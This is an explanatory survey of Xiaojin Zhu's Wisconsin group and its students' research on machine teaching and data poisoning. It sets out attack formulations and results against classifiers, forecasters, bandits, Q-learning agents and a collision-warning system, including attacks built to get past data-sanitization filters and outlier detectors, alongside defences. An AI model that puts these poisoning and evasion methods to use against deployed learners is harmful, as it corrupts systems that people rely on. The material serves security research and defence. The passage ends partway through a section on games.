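# Xiaojin Zhu's doctoral students and their research on adversarial learning

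## Machine teaching, data poisoning and the seven students

Xiaojin (Jerry) Zhu is a professor of computer science at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Zhu's research group works on machine teaching, which means finding training data that leads a known learning algorithm to a model chosen in advance, with as little effort from the teacher as possible. Ordinary machine learning instead starts with the data and computes a model that fits them. The group also works on data poisoning, in which an attacker changes a learning algorithm's training data so that it learns what the attacker wants. Seven of Zhu's doctoral students did much of this work from 2014 onwards: Shike Mei, Scott Alfeld, Ayon Sen, Xuezhou Zhang, Yuzhe Ma, Yiding Chen and Young Wu.

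As Zhu explains on a research page at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, "the math is the same" for machine teaching and data poisoning, and to get from one to the other you "just flip the intention". An attacker replaces the teacher, a malicious model replaces the good one, and the best lesson becomes the best attack.

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples of someone who has a target model in mind but can only use training data to reach it. In the first, a geologist knows how to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic, but cannot copy that knowledge into a student's head and can only choose which rocks to show. In the second, a spam filter keeps adjusting its threshold to the mail it receives. An attacker who cannot access the filter's settings can still send it emails chosen to move the threshold until certain spam gets through.

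### The problem written out

Start with the learner. A common kind takes a dataset D of examples, each an input x with a label y, and picks the model θ that fits them best:

θ̂ = the θ that minimises Σ ℓ(x, y, θ) + λ‖θ‖²

The loss ℓ measures how badly the model does on one example, and the sum runs over all of D. The last term, weighted by λ, penalises large parameter values. θ̂ is the model that the learner ends up with.

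The teacher wants θ̂ to come out close to a target model θ*, and wants to use few examples. Zhu and colleagues write this as follows:

minimise over D: ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² + η|D|

subject to: θ̂ is the model the learner fits to D

The first term is the distance between the learned model and the target. The second is the number of examples, |D|, weighted by η. The constraint is itself an optimisation problem, the one the learner solves, which makes this a bilevel problem. It is difficult to solve because the teacher usually searches over a discrete set of datasets, and the learner's problem has its own solution for each one.

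Both terms can be more general. The distance can be replaced by any measure of how unsatisfied the teacher is, such as the model's error on a set of test questions. The teaching effort can reflect how hard a human student finds each example. The teacher may also fix one quantity and minimise the other, looking for the dataset that brings the error below some limit with the least effort, or the one that gives the smallest error for a given amount of effort. An attacker can likewise look for the least tampering that achieves the goal, or the most damage for a given amount of tampering.

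For data poisoning the formula changes in one place. The victim already has a dataset D, and the attacker chooses a change δ to it:

minimise over δ: ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ + η‖δ‖

subject to: θ̂ = A(D + δ)

A is the victim's learning algorithm, and θ* is now the model the attacker wants the victim to have. The cost term measures how much the attacker changes the data, since subtle changes are harder to detect. Mei and Zhu (2014) used machine teaching to find such attacks in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*. For many standard learners, the two-level problem reduces to a single level that can be solved efficiently.

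The right teaching data depend heavily on the learner. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a teacher uses a single point to teach a line through the origin, y = θ*x. Suppose the target slope is 2. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, learns it from the point (1, 2). Ridge regression, which adds the penalty λ, computes the slope as xy/(x² + λ), so with λ = 0.5 the same point yields 2/1.5, or about 1.33. To offset this shrinkage, the teacher has to supply the point (1, 3) instead, which gives 3/1.5 = 2. That point is not on the target line, so even a well-meaning teacher may have to give a false example.

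### A cut-off between 0 and 1

*Learning with the Help of a Teacher* (Sen, 2020) opens with a smaller problem that allows a teacher and an attacker to be compared. Inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Numbers below some cut-off are negative and the rest are positive. The learner has to find the cut-off and is "consistent", meaning it may choose any cut-off that makes no mistakes on its training data. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.3 and the learner should come within 0.001 of it.

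If n points fall at random on the interval, neighbouring points are on average 1/n apart, and the learner knows only that the cut-off lies between the highest negative and the lowest positive. Getting the error down to ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε random examples, here about 1,000. Zhu and colleagues calculate that a learner that can ask for the label of any point needs around ten, because it can halve the remaining interval with each question.

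A teacher who knows the answer needs two examples, 0.299 labelled negative and 0.301 labelled positive. Any consistent learner must put its cut-off between them, so its error is at most 0.001. For an error of one in a million, random sampling takes about a million examples and the learner that asks questions needs about 20, while the teacher still needs two, placed closer together.

An attacker who wants the learner to learn a cut-off of 0.6 can use the same recipe, with 0.599 labelled negative and 0.601 labelled positive. Since the true cut-off is 0.3, the first label is false and the second is true. For a cut-off of 0.1, the points would be 0.099, labelled negative, and 0.101, falsely labelled positive. One false label is enough in either case, and at least one is necessary, because the true cut-off always agrees with truthful labels and so no honest dataset can rule it out. Zhu and colleagues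 therefore distinguish the honest teacher, who must label every example correctly, from the lying teacher, who may attach any label to any input.

The example makes the attack look easier than it usually is, because the attacker writes the whole dataset, whereas a real victim usually has clean data already. If the learner starts with 1,000 correctly labelled random points, about 300 of them will lie between 0.3 and 0.6, all marked positive. Each one contradicts a cut-off of 0.6, so the attacker would have to relabel or remove all of them to move a strictly consistent learner that far. Adding two points would only leave the learner with no consistent answer. This is why the poisoning formula starts from D and penalizes large δ. The example cannot show how small δ can be for the learners people actually use.

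Two points are also enough in some much larger problems. A hard-margin support vector machine separates two classes with the flat boundary that stays as far as possible from both. A teacher can teach it any such boundary, in any number of dimensions, with two points that are mirror images across the boundary. The teaching dimension, which is the smallest number of examples that teaches a given model to a given learner, is therefore 2. A teacher can use d + 1 points to teach a d-dimensional bell curve to a learner that computes averages and covariances.

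People do not seem to teach cut-offs in the optimal way. In a 2011 study listed on the group's *Machine Teaching* page at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Faisal Khan, Zhu and Bilge Mutlu found that human teachers begin with the clearest cases, those farthest from the cut-off.

### What an attacker knows and can change

Data poisoning happens before or during training. In *Adversarial Attacks in Sequential Decision Making and Control*, Ma (2021) contrasts it with the test-time attack, which leaves the trained model unchanged and alters an input so that the model errs on it. In the best-known cases, a change to an image's pixels too slight for a person to notice makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Poisoning changes the model itself, and therefore also its answers to inputs that the attacker never sees.

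Any claim about an attack or a defence depends on a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows, what it can change and what it wants. In the cut-off example, the attacker knows that the learner is consistent, it can write both training points, and it wants a cut-off of 0.6. The attack fails if the attacker cannot write false labels.

A white-box attacker knows the learner's algorithm and, where the learner acts in some environment, the environment as well. Zhu and colleagues call such a learner a "clearbox". If it is a support vector machine, the teacher or attacker knows its loss function and its λ; if it learns by small successive corrections, they know its starting point and step size. With less knowledge, they are less accurate. The point (1, 3) teaches a slope of 2 only when λ is 0.5. If λ is really 1, the learner arrives at 1.5, and a teacher unsure of λ cannot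 hit the target exactly with any finite dataset. The teacher can still probe the student, for instance by asking it to predict a new case and calculating λ from the answer. The opposite extreme is the black box, where the teacher supplies data and observes only how well the result serves the teacher's purpose.

Assuming that an attacker has full knowledge is useful, though it may seem unrealistic. More knowledge never makes an attacker less effective, so a learner that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand one who knows less. The victim is typically a standard algorithm that treats its data as independent random draws and makes no allowance for someone having picked them.

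### Learners that act

So far the data have been fixed, but in reinforcement learning (RL) a learner, often called an agent, collects its data by acting. At each step the agent is in a state, which consists of the parts of its situation that matter to the decision. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, and the agent adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. On a film site, the state might be what the site knows about a visitor, the action the film it recommends, and the reward the visitor's click or rating.

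Ma points out that such a system is vulnerable because its rewards often come from the public. A group of users can post false low ratings until the site stops recommending a film. The attacker replaces the reward r with r + δ, as in the poisoning formula. Ma's real-world example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, which let malicious users manipulate it into posting offensive tweets. At test time, an attacker can also make a finished policy choose a different action by altering the state it receives, such as the pixels of a game screen.

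Poisoning is harder to plan here than with a fixed dataset. The agent's actions today affect what it sees tomorrow, and those actions depend on the policy it learned from yesterday's data. Changing one reward can therefore have effects long afterwards, so the attacker has to plan over the whole run. To avoid detection, the attacker must also limit both the size and the frequency of its changes, since one very large change may trip an outlier detector and frequent small ones may alert the agent's operators. Ma treats the attacker as a controller that steers the agent's policy through the data, an idea from the engineering field of optimal control.

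With several agents the setting becomes a game, which a designer can also alter for good or harm. Wu (2024), in *Attacks and Defense on Normal-Form Games and Markov Games*, describes the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which each player decides whether to volunteer for a cause that benefits everyone. Without intervention, some players let the others do the work. A designer might change the payoffs so that everybody volunteers, or, if malicious, to force a harmful combination of actions. Wu notes that the mathematical question is the same in both cases.

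### The seven students

According to Tsinghua University's *Alumni* list, Mei came to Wisconsin after finishing an undergraduate degree in 2013. Mei was the first of the seven to publish on poisoning with Zhu. Zhu and Paul Barford both advised Alfeld, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Scott Alfeld* entry, and one or both co-wrote most of Alfeld's Wisconsin papers. Alfeld gained tenure at Amherst College in 2024 and lists the security of AI and machine learning as a research interest.

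Sen's thesis is the closest to teaching in the ordinary sense. Two of its four studies concern lessons for people or for models of people. One is about recognising molecules from different kinds of drawing, and the other is about pronouncing written words. In the chemistry study, a sequence of exercises chosen by machine teaching helped weaker students more than random or expert-made sequences did. Sen joined Meta in August 2020 and works there mostly on detecting bad actors on the company's platforms.

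Zhang and Ma finished their doctorates within three months of each other, on closely related subjects (Zhang 2021, *Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decision Making*). Zhang then spent two years at Princeton before moving to Boston University. Chen graduated in 2023 and in January 2024 joined Wen Sun, a reinforcement learning researcher at Cornell and Chen's co-author on two earlier papers about corrupted data. Wu arrived with a doctorate in economics from Toronto (Wu, *About Me*), which partly explains the turn to games. Wu is an instructor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and has taught the computer graphics course there since 2024, according to the university's *Young Wu* page.

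| Student | Doctoral thesis | Year | Co-adviser | Latest post, with date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shike Mei | not found | not found | not found | not found |
| Scott Alfeld | *Learning in the Presence of Adversaries* | 2017 | Paul Barford | Associate professor, Amherst College (October 2025) |
| Ayon Sen | *Learning with the Help of a Teacher* | 2020 | none found | Research scientist, Meta (undated) |
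| Xuezhou Zhang | *Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decision Making* | 2021 | none found | Assistant professor, Boston University (August 2023) |
| Yuzhe Ma | *Adversarial Attacks in Sequential Decision Making and Control* | 2021 | none found | not found |
| Yiding Chen | not found | 2023 | none found | Postdoctoral associate, Cornell University (2025) |
| Young Wu | *Attacks and Defense on Normal-Form Games and Markov Games* | 2024 (oral examination December 2023) | none found | Instructor, University of Wisconsin–Madison (undated) |

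The students often worked together. Sen, Alfeld, Zhang and Ma wrote a 2018 paper with Zhu and Ara Vartanian, another member of the group. The second chapter of Wu's thesis is joint work, with Ma as the main author. Shubham Bharti, also in the group, wrote with Zhang and Zhu about defending reinforcement learners against policies with hidden triggers.

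## Attacks on learners trained from a fixed dataset

An attacker who poisons a fixed dataset by trial and error has to retrain the learner on every altered version, with no guidance on what to try next. Mei and Zhu found a way to avoid this trial and error for a large family of learners.

### Turning two problems into one

A learner in this family chooses the θ at which its objective, the loss plus the penalty, is lowest. At the bottom of a smooth valley the slope is zero. The attacker can therefore drop the requirement that θ be the learner's best fit to D and write an equation in its place:

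f(D, θ) = 0

Here f is the slope of the learner's objective with respect to θ. If the learner also has limits on θ, this equation and a few more equations and inequalities form the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. The attacker now solves a single problem, choosing D and θ together to minimize the attacker's objective, subject to those conditions.

The replacement requires the learner's objective to be convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, so that any point with zero slope is a lowest point. A non-convex objective can also have zero slope at hilltops and shallow dips, so the attacker might settle on a model that the learner would never choose. Support vector machines, logistic regression and least squares have convex objectives, but neural networks generally do not.

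The same equation tells the attacker how the model moves when the data move. Take ridge regression on a single point (x, y), where the condition is (x² + λ)θ − xy = 0. If y rises a little, θ has to rise by x/(x² + λ) times as much to keep the left side at zero. With x = 1 and λ = 0.5 that rate is 2/3, so moving y from 2 to 3 moves the slope from 1.33 to 2, as in the earlier teaching example. Most learners have no such neat formula for θ, but θ is still an implicit function of the data, and a standard theorem gives its rate of change:

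∂θ/∂D = −(∂f/∂θ)⁻¹ (∂f/∂D)

The last factor measures how much a change in the data violates the condition, and the inverse converts that violation into the change in θ needed to satisfy the condition again. The attacker combines this rate with the benefit of moving θ and the effort of altering the data, takes a small step in the best direction, retrains the learner and repeats. If a step produces a dataset that is not permitted, the attacker moves to the nearest permitted one.

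Small steps work only on data that can change by small amounts, such as a measurement or a price, and not on a label that is either positive or negative. Mei and Zhu (2015) showed in *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* that, for label flips and some other all-or-nothing changes, a simple greedy method reaches at least 39% of the best possible value of the attacker's objective. Another of their 2015 papers, cited in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016), deals with the security of latent Dirichlet allocation, a method for finding the topics in a collection of documents.

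### Wine, spam and ice

Mei and Zhu attacked three convex learners, the first two with the gradient method and the third with an exact formula. The first was a support vector machine that sorts 1,600 wines into good and bad from 11 measurements. The hypothetical attacker wanted alcohol to look like the only measurement that matters. The gradient method reached the target model at an effort of 370, where effort is a weighted sum of the squared changes to the data. A simpler attack, which changed each wine's measurements just enough to fit the target model, needed 515. In the second test, the attacker wanted a spam filter trained on 4,601 emails to ignore the word "credit". Erasing the word from every email would have taken an effort of 390, while the gradient method needed 232.

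The third dataset records how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A least-squares line through the 101 points has a slope of −0.1, or about one fewer frozen day per decade. The attacker wants to hide this warming trend by changing the counts until the slope is zero.

How the attacker does so depends on how it measures effort. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, one large change takes far more effort than many small ones, so the best attack changes every year's count in proportion to the year's distance from 1950. Using the rounded slope, the count for 1900 falls by five days, the count for 2000 rises by five, and the counts between change by less. If effort is instead the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack changes only the count for 2000, because a day added at the end of the record changes the slope more than a day added in the middle.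 That count has to rise by about 172 days. This is less than the total of 255 days in the first attack, but anyone who looked at the graph would notice it.

Mei and Zhu used this to propose a defence. If a defender can work out which parts of the data the best attack would target, analysts can check those parts first, such as the extreme years in a climate record or the word "credit" in legitimate emails. They also warned that much existing work on "robust learning" would not help, since it assumes clean training data and guards only against later corruption.

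The main objection to these attacks is that a defender could filter the data before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested existing attacks against filters that discard anomalous points, such as those far from the centre of their class. The filters defeated all of the attacks. The researchers considered these attacks naive because they were not designed to get past a filter, and gave Mei and Zhu's work as an example of attacks designed to stay within a budget but not to evade defences.

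Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to evade the filters, and these succeeded. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. One of the new attacks uses the same KKT conditions. The attackers knew the defender's training procedure and the clean data, and the classifiers were linear, so the results are for a strong attacker and a simple learner. Still, they show that a filter's success against older attacks is poor evidence of safety. The ice record suggests why, since an outlier filter would catch a jump of 172 days but would have little sign of tampering to detect when no year has moved by more than five.

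### Forecasts from false figures

Alfeld took the approach to forecasters, which matter in markets where one party gains if another predicts badly. An autoregressive model predicts the next value in a series as a weighted sum of the last few, then feeds the prediction back in to predict the value after that. Alfeld and colleagues use a model with two weights:

today = 0.5 × yesterday − 0.6 × the day before

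If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecast is 0.4 for Wednesday, −1 for Thursday and −0.74 for Friday. If an attacker reports Tuesday's value as 3, the forecasts become 0.9, −1.35 and about −1.22. The one false value raises Wednesday's forecast and lowers the other two.

Because each forecast is a weighted sum of the inputs, the attacker can calculate the exact effect of any lie. If the attacker measures distance from the target by squared differences, finding the best lie is a standard convex problem that ordinary software can solve. The attacker cannot reach every target, however. No false values for Monday and Tuesday will produce forecasts of 1, 10 and 10, because the model calculates Friday's forecast as 0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 1, or 4.4. The attack requires knowing the weights, but someone who knows Tuesday's value and sees the three forecasts can calculate the weights from two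 equations.

Despite the paper's title, the model is already trained and does not change, so this is a test-time attack.

Alfeld and colleagues tested the attack on US natural gas prices from 2014, using a model that forecasts the next ten days from the previous five. One attacker wanted peaks in the forecast on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted dips. Both could only raise past prices, by a small total amount. The first attacker got both peaks. The second got the later dip but fell short on the earlier one because it couldn't lower past prices. On 1,000 randomly generated models, the best attack clearly beat both random changes and a greedy method that alters one day at a time.

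This attacker sees all the past values and falsifies them all at once, like a company falsifying its accounts. Alfeld and colleagues left for later the harder case of an attacker who has to act day by day, before the later values exist. Chen and Zhu (2020) took it up in *Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*. Their attacker changes the environment that produces the numbers, so each intervention can carry over into later values. The attacker tries to make the forecasts follow a chosen path over time while intervening as little as possible.

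Chen and Zhu used tools from optimal control. If the environment and the forecaster are linear and the attacker knows both, a classical method, the linear quadratic regulator, gives the best attack. For nonlinear systems they used model predictive control, in which the attacker plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. An attacker who does not know the system first estimates it from observations.

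### Which day to check

The forecaster can also defend against an attack by verifying one of the figures before using it. In *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2017) worked out which figure to verify. They assumed that the attacker knows the model and sees which day's figure the forecaster has chosen, but that the forecaster does not know what the attacker wants.

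A defender who does not know the attacker's motive can prepare for an imaginary attacker whose only aim is to push the forecast as far as possible from the truth, because no real attacker with the same powers can do more damage. Alfeld and colleagues proved that defending against the unknown attacker is equivalent to defending against the imaginary one.

Their small example forecasts Friday as 1.5 × Thursday − Wednesday and Saturday as 1.5 × Friday − Thursday. The attacker may change the inputs by a Euclidean distance of at most one. If the defender checks Wednesday, the attacker can move Thursday by one, which shifts the two forecasts by 1.5 and 1.25, a squared error of about 3.8. If the defender checks Thursday, the attacker can move only Wednesday, and the error is 3.25, so Thursday is the better day to check. By the same arithmetic, the worst error with no check is about 6.9, so checking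 either day roughly halves it.

For ten futures markets, the best check reduced the worst-case error by 78% (the Russian rouble) to more than 97% (silver). These reductions are calculated against a hypothetical attacker and assume that a check rules out any lie about the day checked.

In all ten markets, the best day to check was the most recent one, which also had the largest weight in the model. Neither property reliably identifies the best day in general. Across 10,000 random models, the best day was the one with the largest weight in 55% of cases and the most recent one in 49%. In 24% of the models, it was neither of these.

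### How small is a small change?

So far the cost of an attack has stood in for the risk of being caught. For images, researchers usually make that link with a pixel p-norm. A colour image is a long list of numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel, and if an attack changes the i-th number by δᵢ, the size of the attack is

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, the p-norm of a change is ordinary distance, and as p grows towards infinity it approaches the largest change to any single number. By convention, the 0-norm counts how many numbers changed. An attack counts as invisible if the norm of its change is below some limit. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used such norms. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception.

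Sen and colleagues tested the assumption on people. They altered photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat in ten directions each. Eight were simple patterns, such as random dots or a rectangle in the middle, and two came from well-known attack algorithms, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. Participants pressed a key to strengthen the change step by step and stopped when they first noticed a difference from the original. Of the 68 people recruited online, 42 passed all the attention checks, and the analysis uses only their answers.

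If a norm matched perception, people would stop at the same norm value whichever way an image was changing. These medians show that they stopped at very different values.

| Measure | Image | Lower value at which people noticed | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | Panda | 8,928 (scattered pixels) | 1,068,581 (fast gradient sign method) |
| 2-norm | Macaw | about 1,049 (projected gradient descent) | about 4,402 (every pixel) |
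| Largest change | Cat | 12 (large central square) | 35 (small central rectangle) |

Another comparison rules out every p-norm at once. Sen and colleagues altered the red value of 288 pixels in the cat picture, either scattered at random or grouped around the eyes. Every p-norm assigns two changes the same size if they alter the same number of values by the same amount. But people noticed the scattered changes at a median of 62 steps and the ones around the eyes at 37. Whether people notice a change depends partly on where it falls, which no p-norm takes into account.

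Sen and colleagues also tried three other measures: structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and local patterns; earth mover's distance, which measures the work of turning one image's distribution of pixel values into the other's; and the distance between the two images' representations inside a neural network. None of them fitted either. The 3-norm came closest because it varied least between the ten directions, but it still varied a good deal.

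A proof that a classifier resists every change below some norm still holds after this experiment, but the images it covers are not the same as the images that look unchanged to a person. Sen gives examples using a common limit that lets each number in an image change by at most 8. People don't notice some changes to the cat picture until they are well past 8, so a defence built around the limit can miss them. Some attacks by the fast gradient sign method are plainly visible even though they stay under 8, so they would not fool a human inspector.

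The study used only three photographs, and participants could always go back to the original, which a real inspector may never have seen. However, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) supports the same general conclusion with another example. Slightly rotating a picture changes the pixel norm a great deal, yet people hardly notice.

Sen's chemistry studies used the same methods to help learners. Chemistry students must learn to see quickly whether two kinds of drawing, such as a bond diagram and a model made of touching spheres, show the same molecule. Sen used a small neural network as a stand-in for the student and searched for the sequence of exercises that taught it best. People recruited online then learned more from that sequence than from the alternatives. A further study, with chemistry undergraduates, found the advantage for weaker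 students. The sequence is optimal only for the network, which differs from a real student, so trials with people were needed to show that it helped them.

### Alfeld's work since the doctorate

Sen and Alfeld's 2018 paper with Zhu and others is about training set camouflage, in which harmless-looking data train a learner for a hidden task. It is the last paper with Zhu on Alfeld's publication list, but Alfeld has continued to work on attacks and defences with other colleagues.

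Some later papers extend poisoning to new targets. In 2022 Alfeld, Neil Marchant and Benjamin Rubinstein published attacks on certified machine unlearning, which removes someone's data from a trained model with a guarantee about the result. Alfeld's 2023 paper with Ara Vartanian and Will Rosenbaum covers nearest-neighbour learners, which label a new item by looking at the most similar training examples. These learners fit no parameters, so the attacker has no slope to set to zero and needs other methods. Mei and Zhu had treated the single-neighbour case in their submodular paper.

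Alfeld has also studied attacks on targets other than learners. In a shortest-path attack, an attacker alters a network, for example by cutting roads, so that the route they prefer becomes the quickest. Alfeld and five colleagues published such attacks in 2021 and a defence in 2025. Another 2025 paper, with S. Choi, gives theoretical bounds on the robustness of reduced-rank regression, which predicts several quantities at once from a few shared factors.

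The most recent work includes *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025), which attacks classifiers that label a text as positive or negative. An attacker who can only submit texts and read the scores usually has to try many versions, and the operator can easily spot a long run of near-identical queries. Enhos and colleagues reduced the number of queries by using earlier data to build a dictionary of word substitutions in advance. Their attack needed 27.49 queries per text on average, over 30% fewer than its closest competitor, and succeeded 99.70% of the time. They also developed a defence based on the same approach. Like the attacks on forecasters, these are test-time attacks.

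## Attacks on learners that act over time and on players of games

An attack on a fixed dataset relies on an equation that links the data to the fitted model. A learner that trains while it acts has no finished dataset to put into that equation. Each change the attacker makes also affects later data, so the attacker has to plan a sequence of changes.

### Steering a learner

Engineers use optimal control for problems of this kind. They look for the series of inputs that moves a system from its current state, such as a rocket's position and speed, to a target with the least effort. *Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decisionmaking* (Zhang, 2021) treats a learning algorithm as the system. Its state is the current model w, and the input is the next training example.

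Zhang's learner fits a linear model by gradient descent, making a small correction after each example (x, y):

new w = w − η(w·x − y)x

Here w·x is the model's prediction, the bracket is its error and η is the step size. The example moves the model along x by a distance that depends on the error. The model's current position therefore limits how far it can move next, and an indirect path can be quicker if it passes through positions that allow longer steps.

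Zhang compared three ways of teaching this learner the model (1, 0), with η = 0.01 and x and y each at most 1 in magnitude. The greedy teacher picks the example that brings the model closest to the target at each step. Another teacher moves the model along a straight line, and the planner optimizes the whole sequence of examples at once.

| Starting model | Greedy | Straight line | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
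| (0, 1) | 219 steps | 172 steps | 151 steps |
| (0, 2.5) | 241 steps | 166 steps | 153 steps |
| (−1.5, 0.5) | 310 steps | 305 steps | 259 steps |

Planning saved between 16% and 37% of the greedy teacher's steps. The greedy teacher made fast progress at first and then slowed down.

This teacher creates all the data. Zhang also studied a weaker attacker who can only alter examples as they arrive and does not know what will come next. That attacker uses model predictive control, a method of repeated replanning that Chen and Zhu applied to forecasts.

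### Bandits

The simplest learner that acts is a bandit algorithm, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". It repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, each of which gives a random reward with an unknown average. It has no states to track. A news site faces a bandit problem when it chooses which article to show and counts clicks as rewards.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who wants the learner to keep choosing an inferior arm. The attacker sees each choice and reward, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. Neither the attacker nor the learner knows the arms' true average rewards.

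Jun and colleagues lower the rewards of every arm except the target. The learner then chooses those arms less and less, so the attacker seldom has to act. Raising the target arm's rewards would be wasteful, because if the attack worked, the learner would choose that arm nearly every time and the attacker would have to alter the reward each time it did.

The attacker subtracts just enough from each rival arm's rewards to keep its average below the target arm's by a safety margin, which allows for chance errors in the averages. Suppose the target arm has averaged 0.4 and the margin is 0.1, so a rival's average can be at most 0.3. A rival has averaged 0.3 over four rounds, and its fifth reward is 0.9. This would raise its total from 1.2 to 2.1, but the limit over five rounds is 1.5. The attacker subtracts 0.6 and passes on a reward of 0.3.

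Jun and colleagues proved that this works cheaply against two standard algorithms. One is ε-greedy, which usually picks the arm with the best average so far and sometimes picks at random. If the random choices become rarer in proportion to 1/t, where t is the round, the total cost over T rounds grows roughly as

(Σ Δᵢ) log T + σK√(log T)

Δᵢ is the true lead of arm i over the target, K is the number of arms and σ measures the noise in the rewards. The logarithm only doubles when the number of rounds goes from a thousand to a million. The other algorithm, UCB, adds a bonus to the averages of arms it has tried less often. The total change to the rewards needed to attack it also grows logarithmically.

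In a simulation with two arms, an ε-greedy learner chose the inferior arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 rounds without the attack. UCB chose the inferior arm in all but 2 of 10 million rounds under attack and in 156 rounds without the attack.

The theorems apply to an attacker who can subtract any amount, which real systems may not allow. A click counts as 1 and no click as 0, so an attacker on a news site cannot report −5. The attacks on UCB also began with a large change, which an outlier detector might flag.

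Many companies update their systems overnight rather than after every click. Ma's thesis covers this case for contextual bandits, which also use information about each visitor. An attacker who gets into the records before the update can change past rewards so that a chosen kind of visitor sees a chosen article. The attack no longer affects which data are collected, so the attacker is again poisoning a fixed dataset, a problem that ordinary optimization software can solve. All 100 of Ma's attacks on artificial data succeeded. Such attacks can also change which articles other visitors see, and a defender could look for these changes.

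### A stored record of states and actions

When an environment has states, an action affects which state comes next as well as the immediate reward. Ma and Zhang each devote a thesis chapter to their 2019 work with Wen Sun and Zhu on poisoning a stored record of states, actions and rewards. The victim uses the record to estimate the average reward of every action in every state and the probability of each next state. It then computes the best policy under these estimates.

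The attacker changes only the rewards. It works with action values: Q(s, a) is the total reward that the learner expects if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. The learner multiplies rewards by a discount γ, a number below 1, for each step it has to wait for them. The attacker needs

Q(s, target action) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε

for every state s and every other action a, with a small margin ε. Once the attacker has fixed the target policy, the action values are linear in the rewards. Finding the smallest change is therefore a convex problem, which standard software solves efficiently.

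How much the attacker must change the rewards depends on how bad the target policy looks in the clean data. Let G be the most by which a target action's value trails that of the best alternative in any state, plus ε. If the attacker minimizes the largest change to any reward, that change is between (1 − γ)G/2 and (1 + γ)G/2. The lower limit holds because changing every reward by at most c shifts an action value by at most c/(1 − γ). Raising one action's value and lowering its rival's by that much closes a gap of at most 2c/(1 − γ). With G = 1 and γ = 0.9, the two limits are 0.05 and 0.95. The range is wide, but a patient learner, one with γ near 1, may be vulnerable to very small changes because they add up over many steps.

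The experiments covered a two-state problem, small grids and a simulated vehicle. In the last of these, the attack targeted the vehicle's controller, a linear quadratic regulator, which is the method the attacker used in Chen and Zhu's work. The controller estimated from recorded data how the vehicle moves, and tiny errors in that data were enough to corrupt its policy.

### An agent that is still learning

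The hardest of these targets is an agent that learns while it acts. In 2020, Zhang and Ma worked with Adish Singla and Zhu to attack Q-learning, which keeps a table of action values and corrects one entry after each step. The attacker can change each reward by no more than a fixed limit. The work is also a chapter in both Zhang's and Ma's theses.

If the limit is low enough, no attack can succeed, because the target action cannot overtake a rival that leads by more than 2c/(1 − γ), where c is now the limit. A defender who could cap every change at that level would know the agent was safe. If the limit is above a second, higher threshold, the attacker can always force the target policy eventually.

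How long the attack takes depends on whether the attacker adapts. A non-adaptive attacker decides in advance how to change the reward for each move, while an adaptive attacker also considers what the agent has learned so far. The difference in time is greatest when the states form a chain and the agent starts at one end.

Suppose the attacker wants the agent to turn back in every state. A non-adaptive attacker soon teaches this near the start of the chain, and the agent then hardly ever reaches the far states, where it still has to learn to turn back. If the agent moves forward only by accident, with a 5% chance at each step, the probability of ten forward moves in a row is about one in ten trillion. The expected time for the attack to succeed grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

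An adaptive attacker can first reward the agent for going forward, then teach it to turn back, starting at the far end and working back towards the start. Zhang, Ma and their co-authors proved that, under mild conditions, the number of steps such an attack takes grows only polynomially with the number of states. In their simulations of the adaptive attack on chains, averaged over 1,000 runs, the number of steps in which the agent had yet to adopt the target policy grew in proportion to the chain's length.

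The researchers designed this attack by hand, but they also trained a reinforcement learning algorithm to find attacks. The algorithm's "state" includes everything the victim has learned so far, and its "action" is a change to the victim's reward. With this approach, the researchers don't need to write equations for how the victim learns, which are usually too complicated for classical control theory.

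Ma also applied the control approach to a car's forward collision warning system. The system passes camera and radar measurements through a Kalman filter, which combines noisy readings into a smooth estimate of the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. In a driving simulator, an attacker used model predictive control to alter the measurements over time until the system displayed the wrong warning light. A distracted driver who relied on the light could crash. The attack was easier when Ma allowed larger changes to each measurement.

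### Changing a game so that players choose the target

With several learners, the best action for one may depend on what the others do, so game theorists look for equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own action. A game can have several Nash equilibria, so an attacker who makes its target one of them cannot be sure that the players will end up there. Strict dominance is a stronger condition, which requires a player's strategy to be better for them than any alternative, whatever the others do.

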